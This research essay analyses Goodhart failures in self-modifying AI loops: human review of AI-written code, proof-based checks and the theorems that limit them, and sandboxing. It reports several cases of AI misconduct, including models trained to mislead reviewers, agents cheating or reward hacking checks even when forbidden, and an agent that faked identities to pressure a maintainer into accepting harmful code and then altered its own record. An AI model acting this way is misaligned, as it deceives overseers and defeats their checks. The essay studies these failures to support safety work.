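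False acceptances are harder to count, because nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) classifies 187 bugs from 173 pull requests (proposed code changes that others can inspect before they are added to the main code). *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS with 239 defects that escaped review. The escaped defects are 32% of the total, but this is not a miss rate because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. Operators of a loop could test their own reviewers by planting bad changes, but *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted faults can make detection look better than it is.

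### More changes than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

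The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

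This looks like extremal Goodhart. Human approvals came with written criticism less often at the new volume than at the old one, so the old relation between approval and quality may no longer hold. However, reviewers may have read a change and approved it without comment, and the data cannot show how carefully they read.

#### What flat merge and revert rates show

Merge and revert rates hardly moved. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. It is tempting to conclude that quality held up, but the merge rate is a poor guide because the reviewers themselves produce it. If changes get worse while reviewers become more lenient, the two effects can cancel out, as in this invented example:

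| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are good | 90% | 80% |
| Good changes that reviewers accept | 95% | 97% |
| Bad changes that reviewers accept | 50% | 65% |
| Merge rate | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Bad changes among those merged | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the decision. If many changes had visibly broken the product, reverts should have increased. He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, and found no significant difference.

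But people have to notice a fault before they can undo it, and they were now reading less of the code. In the example, the revert rate would stay flat if the share of bad merged changes that people notice and undo fell from 40% to about 15%. A flat rate also means more reverts in total when volume rises. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they note that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. In a self-modification loop, reverts could be even less informative, because operators have little reason to undo a harmful change that raises the score.

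#### Counting reviews

Counting reviews can also overstate human oversight. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% received no review, and only 16% received any review from a person.

The low figure seems to come mostly from the choice of projects. In projects with both AI and human authors, a person reviewed about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Some of the remaining comments were remarks like "thanks" rather than evaluations.

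A self-modification loop may never produce more changes than people can review. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, roughly six a day, which one person could read. The changes could become hard to review before they become too numerous, because after dozens of accepted changes, a reviewer has to judge a new edit to code that no person wrote and perhaps nobody fully understands.

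### Explanations that win approval

An explanation can make a reviewer more willing to approve a change without making the change any better, which would be causal Goodhart. Reviewers do want explanations from AI authors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated how willing they would be to accept changes that had already passed automated tests, without further explanation. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents gave the AI-generated version a lower rating and 21 a higher one. The difference was in the same direction for all eight types of change, although the order and wording of the questions probably exaggerated it.

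The evidence from real projects on whether a good explanation gets bad changes approved is only correlational. Duma and colleagues cite research in which pull requests were more likely to be merged when the submitter stated what feedback they wanted. They also cite a finding that agents' pull requests were less likely to succeed when the description did not match the code, which suggests that reviewers compare the two at least sometimes.

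An experiment from 2024 tested the effect of appearance more directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a stand-in for human judgement rates highly. One task was to answer questions about a long story and argue for the answer. The other was to write programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training hardly improved correctness, but it had a large effect on the reviewers:

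| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers spent slightly more time on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before. But the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote.

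More reviewers might not have helped much, because these reviewers seem to have shared errors, as judge models do. On the programming task, two people's judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with correctness. If their mistakes had been independent, their judgements would have correlated with each other at only about 0.49², or 0.24.

#### A failed replication

Later work has weakened the paper's main claim that standard training makes models misleading by accident. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story at all. Training under these conditions could teach a model to sound right even though it could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

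Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but restored the missing text and switched to a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The original result therefore depended on something besides the missing text.

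The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the original study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. This may have pushed the model towards dense code that people found hard to read. The original researchers defend the setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, arguing that many companies shorten their training data and that real reviewers often have no time to check long documents.

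The critique seems right that the experiment provides little evidence about well-run training. The human results still show how easily people approve wrong work from a model trained on a reward that cannot measure correctness. A self-modifying agent could end up in a similar position once it runs out of real improvements to propose, because it could then raise its approval rate only by presenting its changes better.

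Operators can test the effect of a proposer's summary by giving two groups of reviewers the same changes, one group with the summary and one without, and comparing their verdicts with results on sealed tasks. If the summary raises approval of bad changes as much as of good ones, it is persuading reviewers rather than informing them. Withholding the summary until reviewers have read the diff may fix this. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study of AI code reviewers in which removing misleading descriptions restored the reviewers' ability to find faults, but warning them about the descriptions did not.

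### An agent that put pressure on a reviewer

An agent can also try to influence the reviewer directly to get a change approved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that did this during a test of its hacking skills. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

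The most serious incident was one agent's attempt to get harmful code accepted into open-source software. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

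This is adversarial Goodhart aimed at a human check. A maintainer may reasonably treat support from several people as independent evidence that a change is good, and the agent manufactured that support. The agent was not modifying itself, and AISI cannot yet tell when it understood that its targets were real. One refusal also doesn't show how often such pressure would succeed. AISI attributes the narrow escape in several of these cases to human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

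A reviewer inside a self-modification loop would be better protected in one way, because the operators control how the proposer can contact the reviewer. The operators can limit the proposer's messages to the diff and the summary, and count endorsements only from people whose identity they have confirmed. But the proposer may submit changes to the same reviewer for hundreds of rounds, and can learn from every decision what that person tends to overlook.

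## Proofs as a condition for accepting a change

A proof checker compares each step of a proof with fixed rules, so a lucky test run or a persuasive summary can't affect the result. A loop could therefore require a proof that each change is beneficial. Someone would have to define "beneficial" precisely enough to prove things about it, and the loop would have to find the proofs.

### The Gödel machine

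*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run in parallel. One part acts in the environment, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. When it finds both, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment, the rewards and the goal. The goal is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime:

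u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. The machine rewrites itself only after proving, for some moment t₁, that

u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent, though it may not be the best possible program. The utility counts all future rewards, so a rewrite that damaged the machine's ability to improve itself would lose value in the comparison.

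Finding the proofs could take an extremely long time. The initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and each program gets a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose the shortest program that finds a useful proof has 20 instructions, each drawn from a set of 32. Its share is then 1 in 32²⁰, so the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the first proofs with the slow one. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that where such proofs are unavailable, current self-improving systems rely on feedback from running programs.

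### What a proof removes and what it leaves

A valid proof holds in every case that the axioms cover, so a change cannot pass because of a lucky sample of tasks. A proof checker can also examine a million candidates without becoming more likely to accept an invalid proof, whereas REUSE needs stronger evidence as a run goes on, and the statistical Gödel machine of Wu and colleagues has to divide a limited error budget.

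A Gödel machine cannot accept a change because of an invalid proof, since the instructions that build its proofs allow only valid steps. It also cannot switch to an easier goal unless it first proves that the switch is better according to its present goal.

A proof cannot show that the formal goal matches what the operators want, or that the model of the world matches the real one. Verified software often has this problem. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a tool that found ten specification errors in six verified systems, and each error allowed an incorrect program to pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The specification accepted any non-negative answer, so a program that returned 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfied it.

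Language models make similar mistakes when they write specifications. In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to require that two numbers have no common factor. It required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Specifying a "better coding agent" is much harder than specifying the largest number in a list, so more such gaps are likely.

Operators can look for gaps in a specification by searching for two programs that satisfy it but give different outputs for the same valid input. *DafnyCert* calls a specification weak if two such programs exist. Sometimes a specification allows different outputs intentionally, for instance when any shortest route will do, so a person still has to judge whether the difference reveals a gap.

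#### The remaining failures in the four categories

Regressional Goodhart can still occur if the axioms ignore measurement error. The Gödel machine can turn an observation into a theorem and combine it with axioms about probability, so its proofs may rest on test results. The proofs will allow for luck in those results if the axioms include a correct prior, but not if they treat measured success rates as exact. For example, the imaginary coding agent uses a search tool that works 88% of the time, and it could switch to any of twenty others that each work 85% of the time. If the operators measure each of the twenty on 100 calls, the highest measured rate will be about 91% on average. A Gödel machine that treats this rate as exact can validly prove that switching gains three percentage points, although it loses three. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that rely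 on proofs must always assume a prior distribution over environments.

Extremal Goodhart occurs if a rewrite leads to conditions where the axioms no longer hold. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written cryptographic routine that packed two bits into each coefficient, which was correct for the smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed all its proof obligations and the tests at the smallest setting, and only tests at the larger settings revealed the fault. A self-modifying agent that moved from small tasks to large ones under such a specification would fail in the same way, although this case was not itself an instance of Goodhart's law because nobody had optimised the routine against a score.

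Causal Goodhart can arise through the reward signal. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine cannot write to these bits directly, but it can act on whatever sets them. If the bits are supposed to report that a robot has delivered a parcel, and the robot can trigger the same sensor with its arm, there may be a valid proof that it should keep triggering the sensor. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, and where the machine may delete its own proof searcher to save time.

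Adversarial Goodhart is also still possible, although the proposer can no longer deceive the checker. A proposer with a different goal can pursue it in any way the specification allows. If the utility function doesn't mention privacy, a rewrite that makes the agent slightly faster and also copies users' files elsewhere can still have a valid proof.

### Why no automatic check can be perfect

All these problems come from errors in the stated goal or in the model of the world. However, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automatic check must sometimes fail even if the score is specified perfectly.

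They treat agents as programs. A program's true value is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A check is a program that reads the incumbent and the candidate, always stops, and accepts or rejects the candidate. Their Theorem 1 states that no check can accept every true improvement and reject everything else.

To prove this, they take an incumbent that outputs 0 and construct a candidate that works as follows:

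1. It runs the check on the incumbent and on itself.
2. If the check accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the check rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the check accepts this candidate, the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so the check has made a false acceptance. If the check rejects it, the candidate is a real improvement, so the check has made a false rejection. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code in this way.

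The argument works for any true value that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program is better than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem from 1953, which implies that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs do. Their proof also shows how to construct, for any given check, a candidate that defeats it.

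#### Searching for one improvement

Theorem 2 shows that a loop also can't be guaranteed to find one improvement among the candidates on offer, even if the search can read the proposer's code. This holds even though finding one improvement might not require judging every candidate correctly.

Suppose the proposer's list consists of one special candidate followed by copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the search on this same list, then outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't. If the search picks it, the search has returned something no better than the incumbent. If the search doesn't pick it, the special candidate is an improvement, and the search has missed the only one on the list.

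#### Random, secret and human checks

A check could flip coins so that the candidate cannot predict its verdict. Suppose such a check always stops, accepts each true improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts any other candidate with probability at most 1/3. Another program could then go through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. That program would make no errors, which contradicts Theorem 1, so no such random check can exist.

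Keeping the check secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, because the construction uses the check's code. But the candidate still exists, so the check cannot be right about all candidates. Moser and colleagues think secrecy defends against particular attackers and weakens as the proposer learns from the check's decisions. It can still be useful in practice, as it was for most models in the Atari experiments.

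The theorems cover only programs that always stop, so they don't apply to a check that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the loop, but it isn't evidence that people judge changes accurately.

#### How much the theorems matter in practice

These worst-case results rule out a check that is right about every possible candidate, but they don't show how often a real check will be wrong. Moser and colleagues stress that self-improvement can still happen and people can still build useful checks for restricted settings.

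The candidate in Theorem 1 is also very unusual, because it works well only if the loop rejects it. Operators would lose little by rejecting it. A more realistic worry is a proposer that learns to predict the check's decisions and uses those predictions to get bad changes accepted. The theorems show that no automatic check can rule this out for every proposer while also accepting every improvement, but only experiments can measure how often it happens.

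### Guarantees under fixed limits

Theorem 3 restores the guarantee by limiting the search in advance. The loop caps each program's running time, the number of proposals, and the time for generating each proposal. It also replaces the true value with a bounded score, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within the time limit.

The loop then runs the incumbent and each candidate, and returns the first candidate with a higher bounded score. This search always finishes, and any candidate it returns improves the bounded score. It also finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one, if each proposal is ready in time. With eight candidates, thirty minutes per run and ten minutes to write each candidate, the search takes at most 9 × 30 + 8 × 10 = 350 minutes.

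The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search to compute the verdict. That takes longer than the time allowed for any single program, so it times out and scores 0. Schmidhuber had answered the objection from Rice's theorem in a similar way, arguing that only a limited number of events occur in a real machine's lifetime.

The guarantee applies only to the bounded score. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of accepted changes that raise this score while true value falls.

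They place current automated research loops in this favourable setting because those loops have time limits and finite numbers of candidates. This seems too generous when results vary from run to run. Calculating an exact expected score would require the environment's probabilities and an evaluation of every possible history. An environment with ten possible observations at each of twenty steps has up to 10²⁰ histories. Real loops test a small sample instead, so their results are subject to the same noise as any other benchmark's.

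### The price of accepting only what is proved

Requiring a proof avoids false acceptances and is more useful than rejecting every change, but it also causes false rejections. Moser and colleagues show that, for the true value used in Theorem 1, any fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements.

The proof system must miss infinitely many true improvements. A computer could list every change the system will ever accept by generating all possible proofs one after another, but no computer can list all the true improvements. To do so, it would have to confirm that some incumbents have a value of 0 only because they run forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every such program. If the proof system missed only finitely many improvements, someone could complete its list by adding them by hand, which is impossible because no computer can produce the complete list.

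The theorem doesn't show how valuable the missed improvements are. Schmidhuber argues that the limit should not worry anyone, because people cannot do much either without a proof that a rewrite is useful. But people and test-based loops often accept changes on weaker evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gained a better file editor by relying on benchmark scores. A Gödel machine could use such evidence if its axioms let it prove that a tested change has a higher expected value. Its decision would then depend on how well those axioms describe the environment.

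Proofs create a further problem when an agent builds a successor that acts on its own proofs. The agent would want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, by Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement. The agent therefore cannot prove in general that a successor using the same system proves only true statements. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although avoiding it does not by itself guarantee that successors keep the properties their designers want.

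### Proving limits on an agent instead of improvement

Some current systems use proofs for narrower claims. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own methods for proving theorems in Lean. A trusted program outside the agent's control checks every proof, so an agent cannot get credit for a theorem it hasn't proved. But Lean only certifies that the theorems were proved, not that an edit improved the agent. A version could still beat others by solving more of the test theorems by chance.

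*L3M* uses Lean to limit what agents may do as they write new tools for themselves. Its main theorems cover seven properties:

| Property | What the theorem covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| File access | A file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders | Links on the disk, which the harness checks at run time |
| Permissions | A new sub-agent cannot get more permissions than its parent has, and no agent can grant itself any | Permissions that a person changes later |
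| Access tokens | The harness creates tokens only for access that the agent's permissions include | Forgery of tokens, which the build process prevents without a proof |
| Budget | An agent and its sub-agents cannot together spend more than the agent's budget | Anything beyond one batch of loans to sub-agents |
| New tools | A tool written by the agent directly uses only approved components | Faults in the compiler or in the trusted code behind those components |
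| Review | Under the default settings, every tool whose effects are neither reversible nor limited in advance goes to review | Mistakes by the reviewer |
| Undo | The harness can restore the old contents of a file after a recorded edit | Failures of Git's storage, which the theorem assumes will work |

The harness admits a new tool only if the code has a permitted form, its type declares what access it needs, and the agent already has that access. The harness can verify these conditions without predicting what the tool will do when it runs, so Theorem 1 does not rule out the checks. It may still refuse a harmless tool because the code does not have a permitted form.

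None of these theorems shows that a change is an improvement or even that a patch is correct. They can help prevent metric manipulation if the operators keep the scoring program outside the agent's folders. They don't protect against lucky scores, unfamiliar conditions, or a harmful tool that stays within the agent's permissions. *L3M* has no theorem about a whole session, and instead uses arguments and tests to support the claim that the checks together confine a malicious program.

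Restricting the agent to tools whose effects are reversible or limited in advance also reduces the number of tasks it can solve. On 37 Terminal-Bench tasks with three attempts each, Claude Opus 5 solved 27.0% at least once with only these tools and 41.7% when L3M also gave it an unreviewed command shell. The difference is about five tasks, and the developers had not yet tuned the harness. They report no measured gains from using it for self-improvement, so how much an agent can improve within these limits remains unknown.

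## Where the four categories stop being informative

Sorting failures into variants is useful if the label predicts what will happen next or suggests a repair. The label does both for a lucky score or a rewritten scoring program. Other failures in self-modifying loops fit two variants equally well, fit one only if its definition is stretched, or fit none.

### Changes that are both interventions and selections

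Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that the same mistake about causes can lead to regressional or extremal Goodhart if the regulator only selects. Suppose a score depends on the goal and on some factor X that the regulator ignores. If the regulator only picks high scorers from the cases that arise, X acts as extra noise and the failure is regressional or extremal, but the failure is causal if the regulator sets X to raise the score.

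In a self-modifying loop, the same change can involve both intervention and selection. For example, the coding agent's instruction to catch every error and return an empty result raises the score by six points without fixing more bugs. The proposer intervened by writing the instruction, and the check then selected it because it had the highest score of eight candidates.

The two descriptions suggest different repairs. The usual repair for regressional Goodhart is to score each candidate more often, but here more scoring makes the failure more likely. Suppose again that true gains have a standard deviation of 1 point and scores have an error of 3 points. If the loop scores each candidate once, a candidate with the instruction beats seven candidates without it about 68% of the time. If the loop averages 36 scorings of each candidate, the one with the instruction wins more than 99.9% of the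 time.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) makes the same point about searches that keep the highest-scoring harness. Such a search amplifies any shortcut the test environment leaves open, even if no proposer was looking for one.

After a round of self-modification goes wrong, it can be hard to tell how much the proposal step and the acceptance step each contributed. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a run in which the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new version whose functional pass rate did not fall. The winning harness wrote code that satisfied the measurement but was not secure. Because this run changed both what the proposer could read and which versions the loop accepted, comparing it with the system's normal configuration can't show whether the extra information or the lax acceptance rule contributed more.

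Manheim and Garrabrant would answer that the variants often occur together but are still useful to define separately. This is reasonable, since an accident can also have two causes. Operators can also still use the practical tests to work out what to repair. But a statistic such as "40% of this loop's failures were causal" would mean little, because it would depend on whether the person counting looked at the proposer or at the check.

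### What a diff shows about goals

Causal and adversarial Goodhart differ in who acted and what they wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal cobra effect, one of their adversarial cases, as a form of causal Goodhart. A diff shows what changed but not why, so the labels in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* do not depend on intent.

The same edit can also arise without hostile intent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that reward hacking can emerge in otherwise well-behaved models under enough pressure to optimise an imperfect reward. In its experiment, 1.2% of the training examples written by a stronger model contained cheating that nobody had asked for. A filter based only on the imperfect reward would keep these examples.

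Recording what the agent does, as well as what it changes, helps only partly. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model to recognise cheating in the logs of agents doing command-line tasks. They set it to flag 5% of honest runs by mistake:

| What the detector reads | Share of cheating runs it catches |
|---|---|
| Full log, including the agent's reasoning | 83% |
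| Same detector with the reasoning removed | 9% |
| New detector trained without the reasoning | 23% |

The detector trained without reasoning picked up commands that inspect the checking scripts, but missed runs made up mostly of ordinary file listing and reading. Establishing whether an agent cheated is presumably easier than establishing why, so the motive will often remain unclear. The reasoning text is also unreliable, because an adversarial agent could omit or falsify it. The agents in this dataset cheated because a prompt told them to, so the results may differ for agents that cheat unprompted.

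An agent that remembers a successful trick would repeat it even if its only goal were to win, so repeated cheating is not necessarily more deliberate than a single instance. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the solution to a word-guessing game in a file and had three models play ten games in a row, with memory carried over between games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. In another experiment, some models still cheated when the prompt explicitly forbade it, which is better evidence of a conflict with the operators' wishes because those models could not have mistaken the shortcut for an accepted method.

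#### When intent changes the repair

The proposer's intent doesn't change how operators repair a flaw, but it does affect how soon they will need to make the next repair. Suppose one in 200 ordinary changes contains a usable shortcut by accident. With eight candidates per round, a new shortcut appears about every 25 rounds, and the operators can probably keep up. If the proposer searches for shortcuts and puts one in every sixteenth candidate, a new one appears every two rounds, and the operators can't keep up by repairing them one at a time.

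Intent also affects which defences work. Hiding the check, as SEAL does, hinders a proposer that studies the check, but not one that produces shortcuts at random. The proposer's summary of a change is probably honest if the shortcut was accidental, but a proposer working against the check may also falsify its summary, tests and logs.

Operators can count how often new shortcuts appear after a repair, and test whether the rate rises when the proposer has more information about the check. If the rate is high and rises with this information, operators should use the adversarial repairs, even if the proposer has nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

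### The same label for harmless and harmful errors

The four labels don't show how much damage a failure does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang address this by writing the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error, and studying G among the highest-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the score is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. If the error is independent of the true value, the outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values of each become rare.

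For example, suppose a candidate's true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error in its score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The loop accepts candidates that score above a threshold. The table gives the average true value of the accepted candidates for three shapes of error, from the lightest tail to the heaviest:

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
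|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

With a normal error, stricter selection keeps raising the average true value. With an exponential error, it stops helping once the threshold passes 1, and the average stays at 0.81. With a power-law error, stricter selection eventually lowers the average. The error in the last column has a density that falls as the inverse fourth power of its size, and for any threshold m above about 1.23 the average true value is m / (2m − 1). As m grows, this approaches 0.5, the average without any selection.

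To score above 5, a perfect candidate needs an error above 4 and a worthless one needs an error above 5. With the power-law error, the perfect candidate is only about twice as likely as the worthless one to score above 5, so such a score is weak evidence of quality. With the exponential error, it is about 148 times as likely, and this ratio stays the same at higher thresholds. With the normal error, the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises.

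All three columns show regressional Goodhart, because the loop selects for error along with true value. An operator who knew only that label could not tell whether to select more strongly or to stop.

Heavy tails can also make selection more reliable. If a few changes are enormously valuable and large errors are rarer than large true gains, the highest scores come mostly from the valuable changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates then approaches 1. When the error has the heavier tail, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.9, choosing fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and at 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. A loop that keeps the best of eight candidates selects the top 12.5%, which is slightly more selective than the second limit allows.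 But this rule is very cautious. In one of their examples, where the true value also had a heavy tail, the harm began only at far stronger selection.

#### When error and true value are related

These results assume the error is independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. Optimising the score then lowers the average true value without limit, even though the error averages zero for every candidate.

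*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption and sorts outcomes by what happens to the true value as selection becomes extreme. Goodhart's law is benign if the score becomes less informative but the true value still rises to its maximum, weak if the true value stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. This use of "strong" is narrower than the 2024 one. The power-law column above shows harm, but it would count as weak because its average ends at 0.5, not 0.

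The paper also gives an example in which a lighter-tailed error does more damage because large errors tend to come with low true values. The average true value is 1 without selection and falls to roughly 1/mᵇ⁻¹ among candidates that score above m, where a larger b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, that is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. A light tail is therefore reassuring only if bad candidates don't also get the largest errors.

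When both quantities are normal, the paper finds only benign effects, but it assumes that true values vary more than errors do. Many loops violate this. In the coding agent's loop, true gains have a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 9. If c is the covariance between them, the expected true gain of a candidate is

E[G | M] = (1 + c) / (1 + 9 + 2c) × M

With c = 0, a tenth of a measured gain is real, as before. With c = −2 (a correlation of −2/3), the fraction becomes −1/6, so a candidate that scores +4.5 has an expected true gain of −0.75. In a noisy loop, a tendency to overrate harmful changes is enough to make selection harmful, even without a heavy tail.

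#### Pass rates and rare shortcuts

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its error can't be arbitrarily large. The theorems about extreme scores apply more directly to measures such as speed or profit. But a rare shortcut that earns a perfect score can have a similar effect on a pass rate. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 passes every test by using a lookup table. Among the others, one in 20 scores above 80%, one in 1,000 above 90%, and one in 100,000 above 95%. If a loop accepts scores above 80%, about one in 500 accepted candidates uses a lookup table. With a threshold of 90%, the share rises to one in 11, and with 95%, to ten in 11.

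Operators could try to estimate the tail by independently grading a sample of candidates, but with 200 random candidates they would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one of these lookup tables. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that nobody can know the error's tail for a general-purpose system, so nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimisation becomes harmful. It concludes that optimisation needs a limit set on principle.

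In fairness, Manheim and Garrabrant never offered the four categories as a scale of severity. But operators who record only a failure's category, and not how serious it is, will have nothing to help them decide which failure to fix first.

### A run that gets worse at every step

The four definitions describe a single optimisation against a fixed score. A self-modification loop repeats this step many times, and each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. Selection errors can therefore accumulate, as they did in the runs that Zeng and colleagues re-scored. Moser and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that a run can deteriorate even without measurement error.

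Their construction uses an even number of tasks and a time limit. With ten tasks, the true value is the number that a program solves eventually, and the measured score is the number it solves within the limit. The starting program solves all ten but always takes slightly too long. Each new version speeds up one task and gives up another:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True value |
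|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A check on the time-limited score accepts all five changes, even though the true value falls from 10 to 5 as the score rises from 0 to 5. The check measures the score perfectly, with no noise, no program refers to the check, and no agent has a goal of its own.

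#### Which label fits

Regressional Goodhart fits poorly because there is no random error to select for. The adversarial variant needs a second agent with different goals, and the construction has none. Causal Goodhart is more plausible, since each edit changes the program's speed, which affects the score. But every edit also lowers the true value, which need not happen in the intermediary case that this resembles.

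Extremal Goodhart fits best, although not in the usual way. When the coding agent in the earlier example cut its reading time, the first cuts helped and only later ones did harm. In Moser and colleagues' run, the first change is as harmful as the last, so there is no safe range for the loop to leave. The score also becomes more accurate, going from understating the true value by ten tasks at the start to matching it at the end. Operators who judged the run by the gap between score and true value would therefore think it had gone well.

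The practical test for extremal Goodhart still works. With a long enough time limit, version 1 solves nine tasks and version 0 solves ten, so the test detects the loss from the first change. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed limit for each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger one. They leave open how fast the decline could be if the proposer adapted to the re-evaluation schedule.

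The re-evaluation also needs the right baseline. With a fixed allowance of one task, SEAL's rule would accept all five changes even if its audit had no time limit, because the rule compares each version only with the one before. Noise makes the problem worse in longer runs. On 280 tasks, the same construction loses one task per round, or 0.36 percentage points, which is too little for ordinary re-scoring to detect. After fifty rounds the loss is 18 points, which a comparison with the first version would easily show.

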